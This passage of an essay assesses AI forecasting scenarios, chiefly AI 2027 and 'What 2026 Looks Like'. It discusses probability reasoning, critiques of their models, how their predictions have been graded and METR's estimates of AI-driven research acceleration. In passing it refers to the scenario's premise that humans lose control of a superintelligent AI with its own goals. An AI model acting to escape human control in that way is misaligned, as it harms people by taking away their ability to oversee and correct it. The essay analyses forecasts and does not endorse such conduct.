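The people in these experiments had no author telling them that the details were improbable. Lifland does say this about AI 2027, and he gave the particular goals of its AI a chance of only 10% or 20%. Including a detail is not a fallacy if the writer knows it is unlikely. The mistake occurs when a reader concludes from the scenario that events will probably go that way. Neither Tetlock nor Tversky and Kahneman measured how well a warning prevents this in a long story.

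Critics can make the reverse mistake and underestimate a scenario's probability by treating its developments as independent. Marcus imagined that the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying them gives about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But the developments in AI 2027 are not independent. If AI becomes very good at research, then faster progress, government alarm and attempts to steal the AI all become more likely. If the first development has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%, roughly 100 million times Marcus's figure.

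A probability of 0.4% would cover only one route to the scenario's outcome. The scenario's main claims are that AI could soon automate AI research, that this could lead quickly to superintelligence, and that humans could lose control of it. None of these requires China to steal a model in early 2027. Harms doubted that theft, thought the leading companies would stay much closer together than in the story, and expected several milestones to come later. He still expected humans to lose control, mostly in 2028. The probability of that outcome is the total across all the paths that lead to it, including his and the scenario's.

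Marcus's multiplication therefore shows that the exact story almost certainly won't happen, which the authors accept, but not that the main claims are false. The story doesn't settle those claims either, so a reader who finds its 2027 convincing still has to estimate how likely events are to reach the same outcome by any route.

### A story with appendices

AI 2027 also came with five research appendices and computer code. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that people may have taken the project so seriously because it combined a compelling short story with seemingly rigorous research. Titotal then examined one appendix, the timelines forecast, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive.

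Part of that forecast extrapolates AI "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The times form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

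Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. Titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later, but saw little evidence for choosing this one.

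Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve and acknowledged that a graph they had posted on social media did not closely match their model's typical results. They defended the main conclusion, saying that, given their other assumptions, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 stayed above 10% even without any built-in acceleration.

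How much this matters for the story depends on what each appendix did, and their roles were very different. After comparing memories with Lifland, Kokotajlo reported that the team had worked on the scenario and the appendices in parallel, editing both for months.

| Appendix | Its part in the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team put the figures directly into the scenario |
| AI goals | Early versions settled which goals the AI has |
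| Security | It supported the theft and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
| Takeoff (how fast AI improves after the superhuman coder) | It helped set the milestones and their spacing, but was mostly a check |
| Timelines | A crude early version informed the choice of 2027, and the published version was mostly a check |

Lifland has estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the model to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. The long list of reviewers is therefore evidence that people scrutinized the scenario, but hardly any evidence that they scrutinized the model.

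Because the model did not generate the story, an error in the model need not be an error in the story, which weakens titotal's criticism of the plot. It also means that the model supports the story less than its graphs suggest. The choice of 2027 rests largely on Kokotajlo's judgment, which may be good but is one informed person's judgment rather than the output of a calculation.

The AI 2027 website called the scenario a best guess informed by trends, exercises and expert feedback. But Lifland conceded that the timelines appendix did not prominently state that it relied on debatable choices as well as data. He hesitated to add such a statement because non-specialists might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The omission mattered because one forum user found that most people he talked to from outside AI research were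 extremely surprised to hear that the forecasting models had not produced the story.

### Possible remedies

The simplest improvement would be to print a probability beside each main choice, conditional on the story so far. If four such choices have chances of 50%, 60%, 70% and 40%, readers can work out that the chance of all four is 8.4%. A scenario should also include a separate probability of reaching its conclusion by any route. Lifland's 10% or 20% for the AI's goals, for example, belongs beside the text, where readers would see it before the next chapter builds on those goals.

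The wording of these probabilities may matter too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead, 25% made this error, and 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A scenario could likewise give its probabilities as counts out of 100 imagined worlds that reach January 2027 as described, with one count for the worlds where the theft happens and another for those where humans lose control.

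In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic discuss their proposal to combine scenario planning, which describes plausible futures, with forecasting, which estimates probabilities. RAND has developed a five-step version with the forecasting site Metaculus that uses crowds of forecasters as well as subject experts and concentrates on factors that are both important and uncertain. Outside forecasters, who haven't spent a year working on the plot, could similarly estimate how likely the main choices are in a scenario like AI 2027.

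Rival scenarios help address Marcus's complaint about alternatives, especially if they differ on the pace of AI and not only on how the story ends. But the judgments of Tetlock's experts became less coherent as they imagined more futures. Readers of several scenarios can guard against this by dividing 100% probability among them, keeping a share for "none of these", and comparing the result with estimates they made before reading.

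Drawing surprises at random from a list could keep a writer from leaving out mishaps or favoring drama, provided the list included boring delays as well as lucky breakthroughs. Publishing the list and the draw beforehand would stop the writer from drawing again to get a better plot. The writer would need to check the list against how often such things have happened in the past, since imagining a surprise in detail can make it seem more likely. The list would still leave out anything nobody had thought of.

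## How the two scenarios have compared with events

The period covered by "What 2026 Looks Like" is almost over, and AI 2027 is 20 months old, so people have begun comparing both with events. Stories are harder to grade than lists of forecasts. In *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch found AI 2027 hard to evaluate because it could not measure how many details were right or how close they came. A grader has to pick out the predictions, decide how much each one matters and choose what counts as a near miss. For example, "What 2026 Looks Like", written in 2021, mentions "Harris' election" in passing, which could be a failed prediction about the 2024 presidential race or background for a point about political campaigns. There is also no agreed standard for a good score, because whether getting half the claims right is impressive depends on how obvious they were.

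### Grading the 2021 scenario

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded 35 claims from the scenario's chapters on 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer printed totals of 8 and 6 in the last two columns, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

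The share of predictions he marked right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. He also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, and he rated all the wrong ones at least speculative for 2021. His impression was that technical claims had done better than claims about society, and that the essay had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Spicer worked alone, spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. One reader noticed that he had checked a prediction about the largest training run of 2024 against a model that used less than a tenth of the predicted computing power. Spicer switched to Grok-2, which used an amount within a factor of two of the prediction. He thought one of the essay's most impressive claims was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but the journalist Clara Collier later listed it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

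That exchange comes from Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk that asked Kokotajlo to assess his own essay. He foresaw that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, and that chatbots would write "notes to self" before answering, which developers now call chain of thought. He also expected developers to organise AIs into "bureaucracies" that check one another's work, much like today's teams of agents. He got the years roughly right too, which he attributed partly to luck. For example, the essay correctly predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

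The biggest misses were political. "What 2026 Looks Like" describes AI propaganda growing rapidly from 2024, while censorship and personalised feeds sort people by ideology. By 2026, liberals and conservatives have separate versions of the internet. The internet did not divide this way. Kokotajlo thought AI propaganda had probably been less common than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion, although he said the true effects were hard to measure.

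These misses have a common cause. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate discussion accordingly. Kokotajlo assumed that this would continue, that AI would make the moderation more effective, and that conservatives would break away. Instead, some companies stopped moderating this way and others moved towards Donald Trump. Because each chapter takes the previous one as given, one wrong assumption led to several wrong claims, and a grader who counts claims will penalise the same mistake several times. A correct assumption can likewise inflate the score, since many of the essay's claims about hype, revenue and investment were likely to come true together once chatbots took off.

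A scenario can also predict the right outcome but get the steps leading to it wrong. Kokotajlo correctly predicted useful AI agents in 2025, but in his story they come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies actually trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he should have worked out the business case, because processing video is expensive and an AI that plays Minecraft would bring in little money. The method is supposed to work by finding the next plausible step, so a grader who gave him full credit for the agents based on the outcome alone would miss this error.

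Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, partly answered Kokotajlo's challenge to write an equally detailed but more accurate trajectory by posting a quick list of his own predictions under the essay the day after it appeared. He expected research models to use web browsers and other software in 2022 and AI to pass the American bar exam in 2023, which GPT-4 did. But he expected models to score only about 40% in 2024 on MATH, a test he had helped create, and they passed that mark in 2022. The list is much shorter than Kokotajlo's story and has little to connect one year to the next, so it doesn't meet the challenge. Still, it suggests that a well-informed researcher could make good technical predictions in 2021 without writing a story.

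### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 team grades its scenario with a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the multiplier at about 0.65 for quantitative measures and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. They raised it to about 0.75 in July.

AI 2027's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether an AI can fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

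AI 2027's accuracy on the same data depends on whether the data are compared with the team's model or with a graph the team shared. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates AI's time horizon on coding tasks at an 80% success rate. The horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, set to match the scenario's speed. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve readers saw on the graph, which contained an error.

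The overall figure also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions into categories, which gave a figure between 0.58 and 0.66. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the depicted pace. They had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. This is sensible for estimating the current speed, but the higher grade partly reflects the change in which predictions were graded. The largest remaining error was on public awareness of AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen, and they wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. A commenter replied that it deserved more trust than their own impression, since they hear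 mostly from people who already care about AI. Public awareness is a poor guide to how fast the technology is improving, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might have been better to leave it out.

The clearest qualitative miss is about China. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI research together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The team found no sign of this in August, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing in December, according to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026). The scenario was closer on the technical gap. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one index of benchmark results suggests about four.

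FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to AI 2027's original timelines forecast but found the scenario far-fetched, so their view is partly independent. By April 2026 they saw many parallels. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding, much as it does in the story. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations. In AI 2027, employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed aside in 2027. The Pentagon declared Anthropic as a whole a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, though a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch counted this as the same political logic, but a stricter grader could call it a different event. Looking for parallels is a generous test, because a long story has many details that could match events, and those that don't are easy to overlook. FutureSearch moved its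 median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

An independent reader has tracked 53 claims from AI 2027. In one 2026 count, 27 were confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 were behind, and 22 were only starting to emerge or too early to test. The scenario's success rate is therefore 51% of all the claims, or 87% of those with a clear status. Neither figure covers the intelligence explosion, the part of the story that interests readers most.

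### The forecast moves later, then earlier

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030 by January 2026. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the delay as support for his scepticism and wrote that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved their medians back toward the present by about a year and a half. METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. By August, his median for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human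 software engineers, was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

Kokotajlo also used AI 2027 as evidence. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are still following it, and then adjusts the dates for the speed of progress. At 75% of the depicted pace, something that happens 20 months into the story would take about 27 months. He calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. This method works only while events roughly follow the story. The pace could also change, as it does in the story once AI speeds up research.

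The largest revision came in November, after METR investigated Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By those figures, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

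Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7 and calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. They had not expected so much acceleration. In August they had judged that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's pace, and their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of reaching this level by November. If METR is right, the 2025 scenario was a better forecast of the acceleration than a model the same team had updated three months earlier.

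The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company could rely on without any human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

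METR's evidence leaves considerable doubt. Its estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and using 1.4 in the same calculation gives an AI-driven acceleration of only about 1.3. The 80% figure is a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

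Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic probably increased the computing power it gives researchers for experiments. He calculates that if this power grew at twice its usual rate, it could make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. In the model he used, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times faster to explain most of the acceleration. That would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, which he finds hard to believe.

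For comparison, Tadepalli cites a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would trade 40% of the team's headcount for access to the newest AI. He calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3. But OpenAI asked researchers to compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the survey leaves out whatever help the older model already gave. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher. His argument about computing power is harder to answer from the public evidence. He also points out that METR studied only AI research, so someone who thinks AI will struggle to gather data in other fields has no reason to change their mind about superintelligence.

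Other readers of the METR report took intermediate positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people are overreacting but thinks many should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

### Compared with other forecasters

A forecast that is somewhat too fast looks better when compared with the alternatives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had expected slower progress, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the worst. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026,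 but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although he relies on the team's own grading for its overall pace. Even AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year.

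The ranking depends on when the comparison is made. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters as a group somewhat overestimated that year's progress. For example, survey respondents expected a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. The results Todd examined are also closely related, since better models tend to raise both benchmark scores and revenue. After eighteen months of fast progress, anyone who expected it will look more accurate, whether they wrote a story, fitted a curve or were simply optimistic.

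### Trend lines and politics

Nardo argues that technical predictions in both scenarios have held up much better than political and cultural ones. Researchers can often forecast what AI will be able to do by extending a trend, but they have no such trend for how Democrats will view the dangers of AI or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo expects such questions to matter more as AI becomes more powerful, so the scenarios' technical record may be a poor guide to how accurate they will be over the next few years.

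The division holds, but with exceptions. Some of the 2021 essay's worst technical errors were about hardware, including new chip factories that opened later than it predicted. The essay did predict the American fight with China over chips, though for 2024, and the fight began in 2022. Kokotajlo also extrapolated a political trend, the leftward lean of technology companies, which then reversed. Trends in computing power have been steadier, partly because companies plan their spending years ahead.

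The team has dealt with part of the problem by leaving politics out of its forecasts, which since August 2026 have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow AI down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the November forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition won't have been met, but nobody will be able to tell whether it would have been right.

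It is also unclear how much the storytelling contributed to the accurate technical predictions. Kokotajlo told Collier that he estimated the size of future models by extending trends in work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He had less of a trend to follow in predicting the sequence from text predictors to chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents. For that, he asked what people could do with each technology once they had it, as the scenario method is meant to work. Writing the story also led him to ask, for the first time, how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings. He correctly predicted that companies would first train them to deny having any and that this would not last.

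However, Kokotajlo has recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic found the 2021 essay about right when it appeared. They and Hendrycks had reached similar views without writing a story. Knowing the field well may explain more of the essay's success than its format does. The essay has also received attention partly because its predictions turned out well. Other people wrote vignettes for the same 2021 workshop, and grading all of them by Spicer's rules would give a better idea of what the method usually produces. In a stronger test, forecasters would write down dated predictions, write a scenario, and then revise the predictions, so that graders could see whether writing the story had improved them.
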